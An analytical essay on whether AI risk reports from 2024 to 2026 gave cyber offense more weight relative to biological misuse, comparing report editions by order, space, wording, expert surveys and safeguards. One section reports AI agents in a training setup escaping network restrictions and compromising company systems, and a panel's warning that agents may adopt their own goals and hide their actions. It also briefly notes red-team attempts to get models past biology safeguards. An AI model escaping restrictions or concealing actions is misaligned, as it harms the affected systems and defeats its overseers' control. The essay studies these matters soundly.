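# Rising weight of cyber offense relative to biology in AI risk reports, 2024 to 2026

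## What it means for a risk to gain weight in a report

An AI risk report is a survey of the harms that artificial intelligence might cause, with an assessment of the evidence for each. Cyber offense and biological weapons usually appear close together in these reports, under the heading of misuse. Cyber offense here means using AI to help break into, steal from or damage computer systems. The concern about biological weapons is that an AI system could help someone obtain, alter or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. (Many reports cover chemical weapons in the same chapter.) Whether cyber offense gained weight relative to biology between 2024 and 2026 depends a good deal on what one counts, though someone who read the reports in order could easily conclude that cyber offense had moved up and biology down.

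Cyber and biological risks both come from skills that also have legitimate uses. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to programmers fixing them as to attackers exploiting them, and a model that can work out why a virology experiment failed is useful for making vaccines. But hacking happens every day and is mostly survivable, while an engineered pandemic may never happen and could kill millions of people if it did.

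### Who writes the reports

International expert panels have the broadest backing from governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the best-known panel, which produces the *International AI Safety Report*, now in its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). He and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair a newer United Nations panel of 40 scientists and experts, all serving in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026). That panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026 and plans a full one for 2027.

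Some governments also run institutes that do their own testing of AI models. The largest body of such results for the general public is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of work and more than 30 AI systems. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists its aims as transparency and better public understanding. The institute also publishes shorter assessments, including one with its American counterpart, CAISI, on the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It also provides staff for the secretariat of Bengio's panel, so these publishers overlap, and agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

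Non-profits and academics have more freedom in what they write. A group like the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, can argue that certain dangers matter most and recommend what to do about them, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations.

Finally, AI companies publish test results when they release a model. They also publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe malicious activity they have detected, and frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies on the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The companies know more than anyone else about their own models and customers, but they have commercial reasons to withhold some of what they know.

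### Five measures of weight

The weight of a risk is how much emphasis it gets in a report. This is too vague to check, so it helps to break weight into five things a reader can look up.

Place is the position of a risk in the order of chapters, the summary and the headline findings. It is the easiest measure to check and probably the easiest to overinterpret. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking before chemistry and biology in its summary, but after them in the body. The 2026 edition from Bengio and colleagues puts biology before hacking in its list of key developments, then reverses the order in the executive summary that follows. Neither document presents its order as a ranking. A single change of order is therefore weak evidence, and a change that recurs across many documents is somewhat stronger.

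Space is the number of pages or words a report gives to a risk. Raw counts mislead when a report grows or shrinks, so a share of the whole report or a ratio between the two risks is more useful. Shares can still change when other topics are cut. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 and dropped topics such as copyright and environmental impact, which by itself gives every remaining chapter a larger share. The ratio of hacking pages to biology pages is safer because cutting other topics doesn't change it.

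Certainty is the strength of the wording about the evidence. Report writers choose phrases such as "no substantial evidence", "mixed" and "strong evidence" with some care, and a change of phrase between editions usually reflects a decision. Each phrase applies only to one particular claim. In 2026, for example, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations, but they also wrote that nobody could yet tell whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. A summary that lists only "strong evidence" for hacking omits the second finding, which is more important.

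Expert ratings come from surveys in which specialists score or rank risks. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A survey may ask about probability, severity or both, and the choice can change which risk ranks higher. Specialists could reasonably rate an AI-assisted hack as far more likely than an AI-assisted epidemic, but the epidemic as far more severe. Readers therefore need to know what a survey asked, and something about who answered, to interpret its ratings.

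Consequence is the action a developer takes because of a risk, such as adding safeguards to a model, releasing it only to selected customers, or not releasing it. These steps cost money and annoy customers, so they are harder to fake than strong wording. Developers can take them before a risk is proven. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A risk can therefore rank high on consequence even when the wording about it is hesitant.

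An invented example shows how the measures come apart. Suppose an institute publishes two editions of a risk report, a year apart.

| Measure | First edition | Second edition | Hacking relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Biology first | Biology first | Level |
| Space | Hacking 4 pages of 100, biology 6 | Hacking 9 pages of 150, biology 9 | Up |
| Certainty | "Little evidence" of misuse for either | "Strong evidence" that criminals use AI to hack, "little evidence" on biology | Up |
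| Expert ratings, 0 to 10 | Hacking 6, biology 8 | Hacking 6, biology 8 | Level |
| Consequence | Companies restrict models over biology only | Companies restrict models over biology only | Level |

Hacking has gained on two measures and stayed level on three. The biology chapter grew by half and still takes up 6% of the report, but it no longer has more pages than the hacking chapter. The expert ratings may have stayed flat because the experts already expected criminals to take up AI, so seeing it happen gave them little reason to change a score. Using the table's figures correctly, one journalist could report that the institute now worries more about hacking, and another that its view has not changed.

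### Three kinds of evidence

Wording, ratings and safeguards all respond to evidence, and the two dangers do not produce the same sorts of it.

The most common kind is tests of what a model can do on its own. The UK AI Security Institute uses question sets that a computer can grade, and "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It also sets longer tasks, such as writing a laboratory protocol, and runs exercises on a cyber range, a mock computer network built for attacking. These tests are easy to repeat, and the institute normally gives each model ten attempts at a task. Hacking tests can come very close to the real act, because a practice network can run the same software as a real one. But most tests isolate one skill instead of covering a whole attack, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A model that does well when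 it can read a program's source code may also do much worse without it, and many real attackers don't have the code. Biology tests are further from the real act, because the model produces only text and somebody has to judge whether it would work at a laboratory bench. The UK institute has checked some model-written protocols in a real laboratory, which helps, but a sound protocol is still a long way from a weapon.

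Model tests miss uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with a baseline such as internet search alone. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have an AI system with people who do not. Researchers can in principle run such studies for both hacking and biology. A hacking study can use a practice network, but a biology study mostly has to use a proxy task, a harmless job that resembles a step in weapons work, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Performing the real task could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the results could help someone do harm.

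Records of real misuse are the most direct evidence, and hacking produces many of them. An intrusion leaves malicious code and log files behind, and the victim often calls in investigators. If the attacker used a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it may also have the conversation. But the records rarely show how much the AI mattered. A rise in reported attacks may come from attackers using AI, defenders getting better at detecting attacks, or something unrelated to either.

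Biology rarely supplies records of this kind, partly because few people try to make such weapons. Those who do need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill that no chatbot can provide. Bengio (2025) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that real attempts still took substantial resources and expertise beyond what AI offered, and that much of the relevant research was classified. Governments are especially unlikely to publish what they know about other states' programs.

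Private companies hold some records, and parts of these have become public. Hundreds of users around the world have asked ChatGPT and similar systems about dangerous pathogens, and in several cases the systems gave detailed instructions, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט*, from the Israeli news site Maariv, reports that the accounts of users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons were blocked, but that the authorities did not know. Such incidents can stay inside a company indefinitely. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a misuse report that covered weapons work, and *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, by the journalist Elgan (2026), states that this work included attempts at biological weapons.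 The headline overstates that claim, since an attempt may not produce a weapon, and the first cases Elgan describes concern missiles.

Some records do exist for biology, but they are mostly records of requests to chatbots. A request is much weaker evidence than a break-in, because a stolen database is a harm that has already happened. A request shows only that someone was interested, curious, or testing the chatbot's filters. It doesn't show whether the person had a laboratory, whether the answer was correct, or whether a search engine would have done as well.

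This imbalance especially affects the certainty measure. The wording on hacking can grow firmer each year simply because cases accumulate. But the wording on biology could stay cautious for years even if the danger were growing just as fast, because only an attack would settle the matter. Bengio's 2025 report calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma": acting early risks measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. The United Nations panel described a similar problem in 2026. The dilemma applies to both dangers, but it is more severe for biology, where there are few small disasters to learn from before a large one.

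### The starting point in 2024

By 2024 biology was a common lead example of catastrophic misuse. The Center for AI Safety had put bioterrorism first among malicious uses in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), arguing that attackers have the advantage over defenders and that an engineered pandemic could threaten humanity's existence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) still lists terrorists with bioweapons before terrorists who attack critical infrastructure by computer, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still counts biology among the most concerning cases of misuse. The case rested on severity and on the attackers' advantage. One estimate cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is that developing a new virus costs around $100,000, while developing a vaccine against it costs over $1 billion. The 2024 interim report from Bengio gave biology slightly more space than hacking, about two pages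 against a page and a half, but covered hacking earlier. Its malicious uses start with scams, which were already well documented, and end with biology, so the order seems to follow the state of the evidence and not the size of the danger.

Direct evidence was thin for both risks. Bengio found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks. Models had hacked a highly insecure website in tests but failed at tasks that required planning over many steps. He also found no strong evidence that the systems of the time posed a biological weapons risk. The few available studies gave no clear sign that a model helped more than the internet did, and none had tested whether it helped people with hands-on laboratory work. In one striking demonstration, students with no background in biology used chatbots to collect sensitive information within an hour, but such a demonstration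 cannot measure uplift without a comparison group. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in late 2024 that AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information. Bengio judged the two risks by different standards. He doubted that AI could do difficult hacking by itself, but accepted that it could already scale up simpler operations such as tricking people into giving away passwords. In biology, he doubted that the models of the time gave an attacker any advantage over a search engine.

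## The International AI Safety Report, edition by edition

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the best single source for judging whether cyber offense gained weight relative to biology, because Bengio has chaired every edition and each full edition covers the two risks in neighboring sections. Governments commissioned the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The interim report came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

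Two shorter Key Updates appeared between the full reports. The *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October and covered new AI capabilities and what they meant for several risks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained the same day in an opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management, so it matters less for this comparison.

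Cyber offense gained weight relative to biology over these editions, almost entirely after January 2025, even though the cyber section did not get longer. The wording on biology also became firmer.

| | Bengio, May 2024 (interim) | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 (Key Update) | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Hacking, then biology | Hacking, then biology | Biology, then hacking (in the foreword) | Hacking, then biology; reversed in the list of key developments |
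| Pages on hacking / biology | About 1.5 / 2 | 7 / 9 | Too short to compare | 7 / 7 |
| Works cited on hacking / biology | 20 / 29 | 29 / 70 | Too short to compare | 92 / 81 |
| Key statement on hacking | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Attackers are beginning to use AI; risks growing but limited for now | Attackers and defenders increasingly use AI | Strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI; effect on overall harm uncertain |
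| Key statement on biology | No clear current threat; future threats hard to rule out | Growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers to weapons; real-world effect unclear | Developers added safeguards as a precaution | AI matches or beats experts on many tests; substantial uncertainty about risk in practice |
| Evidence gaps on hacking | No separate list | Few tests of complete attacks, or of people and AI attacking together | Test scores may not carry over to realistic work (a general warning) | Tests can mislead in either direction; incident reports rarely show how much AI mattered |
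| Evidence gaps on biology | Few studies of uplift, none of hands-on laboratory work | Inconsistent tests; much key evidence is secret | The same general warning | Studies of real uplift are rare, expensive and legally constrained |

### Order and length

Hacking comes directly before biology in the main text of all three longer reports. This order dates from 2024, so it doesn't show that hacking had overtaken biology by the 2026 edition. The biology section's title changed from "Dual use science risks" to "Biological and chemical attacks" and then to "Biological and chemical risks", while "Cyber offence" became "Cyberattacks". These changes may reflect a judgment about which attacks are really happening, or an editor may just have preferred the new titles.

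The section lengths changed more. The January 2025 edition gave hacking seven pages and biology nine. The 2026 edition cut biology to seven and left hacking unchanged. Hacking's share of the chapter on risks rose from about 7% to about 13%, but only because the chapter shrank from 96 pages to 52.

Even the equal page counts slightly overstate the coverage of hacking. The 2026 cyber section includes a box about attacks on AI systems themselves, which is a different subject, and a long table with rows on phishing and influence operations, largely for comparison. The biology section has also broadened. The Bengio interim report left out chemical weapons for lack of scientific work on them, but both full reports cover them.

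The number of works cited shows a clearer change. In January 2025, the report cited 70 works on biology and 29 on hacking. Thirteen months later it cited 81 on biology and 92 on hacking, with about three times as many hacking references in the same seven pages. Citation counts are a crude measure of evidence, since two weak papers count for more than one good one, but they help with the timing. Biology gained between the interim report and the first full report, and hacking gained between the first full report and the second.

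### The wording on hacking

The May 2024 edition of the International AI Safety Report expressed doubt that AI could carry out difficult attacks. The January 2025 edition reported that attackers were beginning to use AI, and called the risks "growing but currently limited". State-sponsored groups had reportedly used it to translate technical papers, study publicly known flaws, fix errors in scripts and make malicious software harder to detect. These are supporting tasks, and no published system had yet broken into a real network on its own. The report described the risk as at least partly manageable in principle.

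According to the same edition, AI would probably tip the balance toward attackers if it automated the tasks needed for an attack but not the matching defenses, or if attackers had access to the best AI and some defenders didn't. Hospitals were an example of such defenders, since they have little money for security and run complicated old networks. Old software was another concern because, while AI might catch flaws in new code before anyone uses it, much existing code has never had such a check. Fixing that code is slow because administrators have to test every change before putting it into service.

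Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was "strong evidence" of criminals and state-sponsored attackers using AI in their operations, and they no longer described the risk as limited. An AI agent had found 77% of the flaws in real software in a leading competition. In November 2025, an AI company had reported a real intrusion in which the attacker used its models for 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues took a less definite position than Bengio had a year earlier on whether attackers or defenders would gain more, calling it uncertain and partly dependent on choices about who gets access to the models. They added that defenders in critical sectors, unlike attackers, have to wait for standard ways of checking that AI tools are reliable.

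The wording on hacking therefore became much firmer about who uses AI and what they use it for, but not about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in the end.

### The wording on biology

The wording on biology also became stronger, but mostly earlier than the wording on cyber offense. The interim report said that AI did "not present a clear current threat" in biology and attributed the concern to "some experts". The January 2025 edition described growing evidence that AI lowered some barriers to biological and chemical weapons, for novices and experts alike. One reason was OpenAI's new o1 model. Evaluators preferred its plans to those of people with relevant PhDs 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its estimate of the biological risk from low to medium. Recent progress made it increasingly hard to rule out large-scale dangers from models in the near future, and the report called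 the resulting policy problems urgent.

The edition describes hacking more mildly, as a limited risk that is at least partly manageable. Bengio also observed that biological weapons had "taken centre stage" in AI safety summits. Biology's relative weight in the series probably peaked in January 2025, when it received nine pages to hacking's seven and more than twice as many references.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made stronger claims about what models could do. They reported that AI now matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that one model had outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Researchers had also used an AI model trained on biological data to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people.

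The International AI Safety Report also changed its position on whether AI helps more than the internet does. In 2024, the available studies did not clearly show that it did. By 2026, controlled studies and new tests suggested that AI could help substantially more, though Bengio and colleagues wanted larger studies to confirm this and still called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. Some experts thought novices would still find it significantly challenging to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out the complex procedures. Bengio and colleagues had therefore become more confident about what models could do, but not much more confident about how this affected the chance of an attack.

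The statements about capability describe both dangers as rising, so a reader who followed only those might not notice a shift between them. The shift appears in the statements about real events, where Bengio and colleagues could cite intrusions for hacking but only tests and studies for biology.

The stated evidence gaps changed in a similar way. The January 2025 edition was the first to set them out systematically, and the gaps for hacking were mostly about ability, such as whether AI could carry out a complete attack and how well it would work alongside a skilled person. By 2026 there was also the question of how much difference AI makes to attacks that are already happening. The main gap for biology, whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work, has hardly changed. In May 2024 nobody had tested this. In January 2025 there were still no published results on how well novices do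 such work with AI instructions. By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped pay for a further study of novices but had not reported its results.

### What the 2026 edition did not find

Bengio and colleagues cited "strong evidence" that attackers use AI, but they knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human steering. AI systems could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. They issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors without help. They also could not break encryption, which takes more precise numerical reasoning than they had.

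Security researchers had found malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and has it write new code to get past antivirus programs. Bengio and colleagues regarded this malware as experimental. An AI provider can disable it by suspending the attacker's account, and models at the time were too large to build into the malware itself.

They were also cautious about how much AI had contributed to the growth in attacks. Their table of threats compares trends between 2024 and 2025 and estimates AI's part in each:

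- **Phishing and deepfakes:** AI very likely contributed to the increase.
- **Theft of data and passwords:** AI's contribution seems limited and probably secondary to other causes, though some of the attackers could hardly have acted without it.
- **Development of attack tools:** AI seems to have contributed, but again probably as a secondary cause.

The firmest of these judgments is about phishing, which is outside the section's scope. For theft and attack tools, which are much closer to what people normally mean by hacking, Bengio and colleagues thought other causes mattered more than AI. So far, AI had mainly made existing methods faster or larger in scale and had not created new kinds of attack.

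All of these findings rest on evidence published before December 2025, which is easy to forget when quoting the edition late in 2026. AI systems have improved a great deal since that cutoff, and a finding that nobody has reported a certain kind of attack becomes outdated once somebody reports one.

### Other explanations for the change

Hacking's gain may reflect how Bengio's team produced the 2026 edition more than any change in the dangers. One possible reason is the edition's narrower scope, which covers only "emerging risks", those at the frontier of what AI can do. Cutting topics explains hacking's larger share of the risk chapter, but it doesn't directly explain the gain on biology, because the edition kept both subjects.

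In the January 2025 edition, the sections on individual risks ran from four to eleven pages. In 2026 they run from five to eight and share a fixed set of headings, such as "Updates" and "Evidence gaps". If the editors wanted sections of similar length, a nine-page section on biology was bound to shrink. The equal page counts are therefore weak evidence that anyone considered the biological danger less serious. But a length limit would not explain the change in wording from "growing but currently limited" to "strong evidence".

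The writers also changed. Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the interim report and the first full report, while Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the second. Only 13 of the 2026 edition's 33 writers had been in the writing group for the January 2025 edition. One of them, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, was also in the 2024 group and has co-written tests of AI hacking that the report cites. No edition credits individual sections to particular writers, so it is hard to say how much the turnover affected the coverage of cyber offense or biology.

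Clare and Prunkl also led the October 2025 Key Update, so any preference they had for hacking should have been visible there. Bengio and colleagues included new safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse among its five highlights, but did not mention hacking. Four months later, the same lead writers listed real-world cyberattacks among seven key developments, just after biology. The intrusion with 80–90% automation had become public in November, between the two publications. New evidence seems to explain the added attention to cyberattacks better than new writers do, although one comparison can't settle it.

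Reliance on company sources is a more serious concern. In the 2026 reference list an asterisk marks any work that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half its authors at such a company. The earlier editions also use asterisks, apparently by much the same rule. This is how many of the works cited in each section carry one:

| Edition | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 29 (10%) |
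| Bengio, January 2025 | 9 of 29 (31%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 32 of 92 (35%) | 18 of 81 (22%) |

The hacking sections have always relied more on company sources than the biology sections have, but the share of company sources has risen only slightly in hacking and has roughly doubled in biology. A general shift toward company sources would therefore have helped biology at least as much as hacking, so it cannot explain why hacking's relative weight grew.

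The most important claim depends more on companies than the overall share suggests. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited six works for their accounts of underground markets in AI hacking tools, state-linked groups using AI, and the November intrusion. All six carry an asterisk. Two of the companies behind them, Anthropic and Google, also had staff or divisions among the industry reviewers of the draft. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because only the provider can see the conversation when an attacker uses a commercial model. But a company has much more reason to publicize the attacks it stopped than the ones it missed.

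Bengio and colleagues also noted that AI companies now frequently report attempts to misuse their systems for attacks. The increase in reports probably reflects both more misuse and more reporting of it. A modest number of sound reports is enough to establish that attackers use AI, but the increase does not reliably show how fast that use is growing, and Bengio and colleagues made no confident claim about its growth.

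The biology evidence has the same weakness, because the uplift study that found substantial help from AI came from Anthropic, which was testing its own model. A reader who discounts company evidence should therefore discount the firmest new statements about both biology and cyber offense. That would leave the independent work, including the competition on finding software flaws and the virology test. Those two concern what models can do, and on that point both dangers had moved in the same direction.

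### Bengio's own statements and the latest update

The editions carry a notice that they do not necessarily represent the views of their chair, Bengio. He gave his own view most directly in a note in the January 2025 edition. Between the end of writing on December 5, 2024, and publication, OpenAI released early results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. One result was a breakthrough that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. He wrote that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence for "risks such as cyber and biological attacks", and that the trends behind o3 could have profound implications. He also wrote that there was no information yet to confirm or exclude major new dangers, and asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the team finished its assessments.

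In his foreword to the October 2025 update, he again named both, this time with biology first, among the areas where better reasoning and longer autonomous work were creating new challenges. His foreword to the 2026 edition mentions neither. He did not rank them in any of these texts. He seems to see both risks as results of the same general progress in AI. If so, hacking could become more dangerous without biology becoming less dangerous.

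No Key Update appears to have been published since the February 2026 edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted two updates in the series on June 1, 2026, when it last revised *Second key update* (2025), its page about the November document. The *International AI Safety Report* has therefore yet to assess any evidence published in 2026.

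## Whether other reports and expert surveys show the same change

The *Preliminary Report* of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, came out in July 2026 and covers some evidence from that year. It emphasizes hacking much more than biology. Because it is a first edition, it can't show whether the panel's emphasis has changed.

The UK AI Security Institute is more useful for a comparison over time, because it has published work on both cyber and biological risks since May 2024. It has only one *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, and its blog listed no second edition in late November 2026. The closest earlier equivalent is *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a May 2024 post about tests of five language models. Any comparison therefore has to use different kinds of publication, which makes it weaker than a comparison of two editions of the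 same report.

### Place and space

The order in which the UK AI Security Institute names the two risks means very little, because it has varied. In May 2024 the institute listed hacking first. In October 2024 it put chemical and biological misuse ahead of cyber offense in its testing priorities, and said it included both because the harm could be particularly large in scale. The Trends Report then used one order in its summary and the other in its main text.

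The space given to each subject is more informative. The Trends Report's chapter on dangerous capabilities has five figures on chemistry and biology and three on hacking, and its chapter on AI agents has one more on hacking. By this count, chemistry and biology together were still slightly ahead at the end of 2025.

In 2026 the institute published far more about hacking. Ten of the titles on its blog between January and late November contain the word "cyber", and only two posts are about biology, both from October 26. In 2025 no title mentioned either subject. Seven of the ten cyber posts measure how well models hack, and the other three are about defense, fraud and an incident during the institute's own testing. The two biology posts are about protecting specialized biological models. One tests whether removing dangerous data from a protein model's training makes it safer, and the other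 whether coding agents can rebuild biological tools from published papers. Neither measures how much a general-purpose chatbot would help someone make a weapon.

Ten posts to two is a big gap, but I would not read it as a ranking.

Posts on the UK AI Security Institute's blog tend to follow model releases, and three of the ten assess a single new model. The institute also withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, which probably affects biology more than cyber. The Trends Report mentions further biological testing, including tests against companies' own risk thresholds, but the institute did not publish the results. What appears on the blog may therefore differ from what the institute studied.

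The UN panel's report gives even more weight to cyber offense relative to biology. The key points of its security chapter begin with cyberattacks, and the chapter includes a box on AI hacking skills that runs over two pages. Biological misuse gets a clause near the end of that box, a short paragraph in a list of evidence gaps, and a sentence about the panel's mandate. Elsewhere the report mentions biology mostly as an area where AI brings benefits, for example in drug design and vaccine development.

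The UN panel's mandate may explain part of this. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, and the panel concluded that the military side of chemical and biological misuse was outside its remit. It did not explicitly exclude military hacking. But the mandate does cover chemical and biological weapons made by terrorists or other private groups, and the panel still wrote very little about them.

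### Certainty

The panel's summary lists hacking among current harms and states that criminals and other bad actors "have been documented" using AI to assist in cyberattacks. Biotechnology appears only in the next paragraph, which is about the future, as one of six fields in which novices might misuse AI. Those fields also include disinformation, financial manipulation and cybersecurity, so hacking counts as both a present and a future harm.

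The long box on hacking, though, is mostly about Anthropic's Mythos model finding flaws in widely used software, including some that decades of human review had missed, and it describes no attacks by criminals. The findings come from Anthropic and Mozilla, which used the model to check its Firefox browser. They are good evidence of what AI can do, but they come from a developer and an early user, and they don't show how often attackers have used AI to find flaws.

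On biology, the panel wrote that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered agents. This is arguably a firmer claim than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed five months earlier. But the panel cited no studies to support its claim and added that the extent of the risk was poorly understood. It listed biological and chemical misuse among seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

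The panel's list of gaps does not include hacking, which is a little surprising. The omission makes the evidence on hacking look more complete than it is, because the panel's report does not settle how much AI has added to attacks overall, a question Bengio and colleagues had left open in February.

The UK institute's wording changed over time. In December 2025 it was more confident about models' abilities in biology than in hacking. It said models had "far surpassed" PhD-level experts on some specialist questions, and its internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a language model. On hacking, it said models were "just beginning" to complete expert-level tasks and still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks.

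By spring 2026 the institute had reported that two models could complete one of its simulated multi-stage attacks from start to finish. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it also estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight. Its blog has no comparable update on general-purpose models and biology. The institute's public statements about hacking therefore became firmer in 2026, while those about biology changed little.

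### Break-ins without a human attacker

In September 2026 the UN panel released its first thematic brief, a short report on a single issue. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines a computer break-in involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of both companies' systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

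The panel treated the incident as a warning about loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected basic security. But it considered a different problem more serious: training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

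In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) questioned why the panel had picked this case and framed it as a problem with AI agents. They argued that the panel had neglected corporate liability and presented a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. The press release does mention the security failures, but the panel clearly treated them as secondary.

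This disagreement matters for measuring weight, because the same break-in could be counted as hacking, loss of control or corporate negligence. Under the panel's heading, it doesn't add another serious incident to hacking, even though the damage was to computer systems. The panel's choice seems reasonable for a comparison of misuse risks, since nobody was using the agents to attack Hugging Face, but a criminal would want the same skills. Biology has no close equivalent, because an agent that misbehaves during a test can reach other computers much more easily than it can reach a laboratory.

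Events also seem to have influenced the panel's choice of subject. In July it had named several possible topics for briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. The list, which the panel said was incomplete, did not include loss of control, hacking or biological misuse. An incident that summer led the panel to produce a brief on AI agents by September, but it has not yet produced one on biology, where it had identified a gap.

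The UK institute has also turned to the behavior of agents. Its newest report on trends, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), examines whether monitors can catch agents doing something undesirable. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. By late 2026, then, attention was divided among hacking, biology and loss of control.

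### Expert ratings

The best-known recent survey cannot show whether experts consider cyber offense or biology the worse danger. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts to judge the likelihood and severity of 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. Axios reported the results in July 2026 in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

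These were the five highest, on the assumption that companies and other organizations stay on their current course:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 21% |
| Centralized power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18% |
| Competitive pressure on developers | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

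The second category covers hacking as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Suppose one expert thinks there is an 18% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack and a 3% chance of a catastrophic biological attack, and another expert thinks the reverse. If they ignore other weapons and assume that the two catastrophes never happen together, both will answer 21%, even though they disagree about which danger is greater.

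The probability that at least one of several events happens can't be lower than the probability of the most likely one, or higher than the sum of all their probabilities. An answer of 21% therefore implies that the expert puts neither hacking nor biology above 21%, but little else. Repeating the survey would not separate these risks, because a rise to 30% in a later year could come from hacking, biology, nuclear weapons or some mixture.

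The top category doesn't help either, because it also includes weapons development and cyber offense, along with deception and misaligned AI. It therefore overlaps with the second category, and adding the two percentages would count some catastrophes twice.

The definition of catastrophe also makes it hard to compare cyber and biological risks. An outcome qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A cyberattack could meet the financial test without killing anyone, while the main fear about an engineered pandemic is the deaths. Even separate percentages for the two would therefore not show which the experts considered more severe. Axios's opening line, about a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions", is easy to misread for the same reason.

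To settle the ranking, researchers would have to ask experts about hacking and biology separately, use the same measure of harm for both, and survey the same experts again later.

### Consequence

Companies' model safeguards show the clearest movement toward biology. The UK AI Security Institute's Trends Report describes two attempts to get leading models, released six months apart, to answer requests for help with biological misuse. The first took an expert ten minutes using a publicly known trick, while the second took over seven hours and required a new method. The institute saw much less progress outside biological misuse.

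This doesn't necessarily mean that companies worried less about hacking. The institute noted that misuse may be easier to block without hindering legitimate users when the capability involved has few harmless uses. Hacking is harder to block this way because defenders also routinely look for software flaws.

In 2026, according to the UN panel, developers held back some models with advanced hacking skills from general release and gave access only to selected organizations. Judged by what developers did, biology gained weight before hacking, because it had already led them to strengthen safeguards.

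### Which publications moved

Of the publications here, only the *International AI Safety Report* and the UK institute's work can be compared over time on more than the order of the risks. Both came to give hacking more space, and to describe it with more certainty, relative to biology. The institute had also recorded an earlier shift toward biology on another measure, consequence.

| Publication | Toward hacking | Toward biology | No clear change, or impossible to tell |
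|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 to February 2026 | Space, certainty | None | Place |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2024 to December 2025 | None | Consequence | Place |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 to November 2026 | Space, certainty | None | Place |
| UN panel, July 2026 | None; a first edition that favors hacking on space and certainty | None | All measures |
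| MIT survey, reported by Axios | None | None | Expert ratings, because of the joint category |

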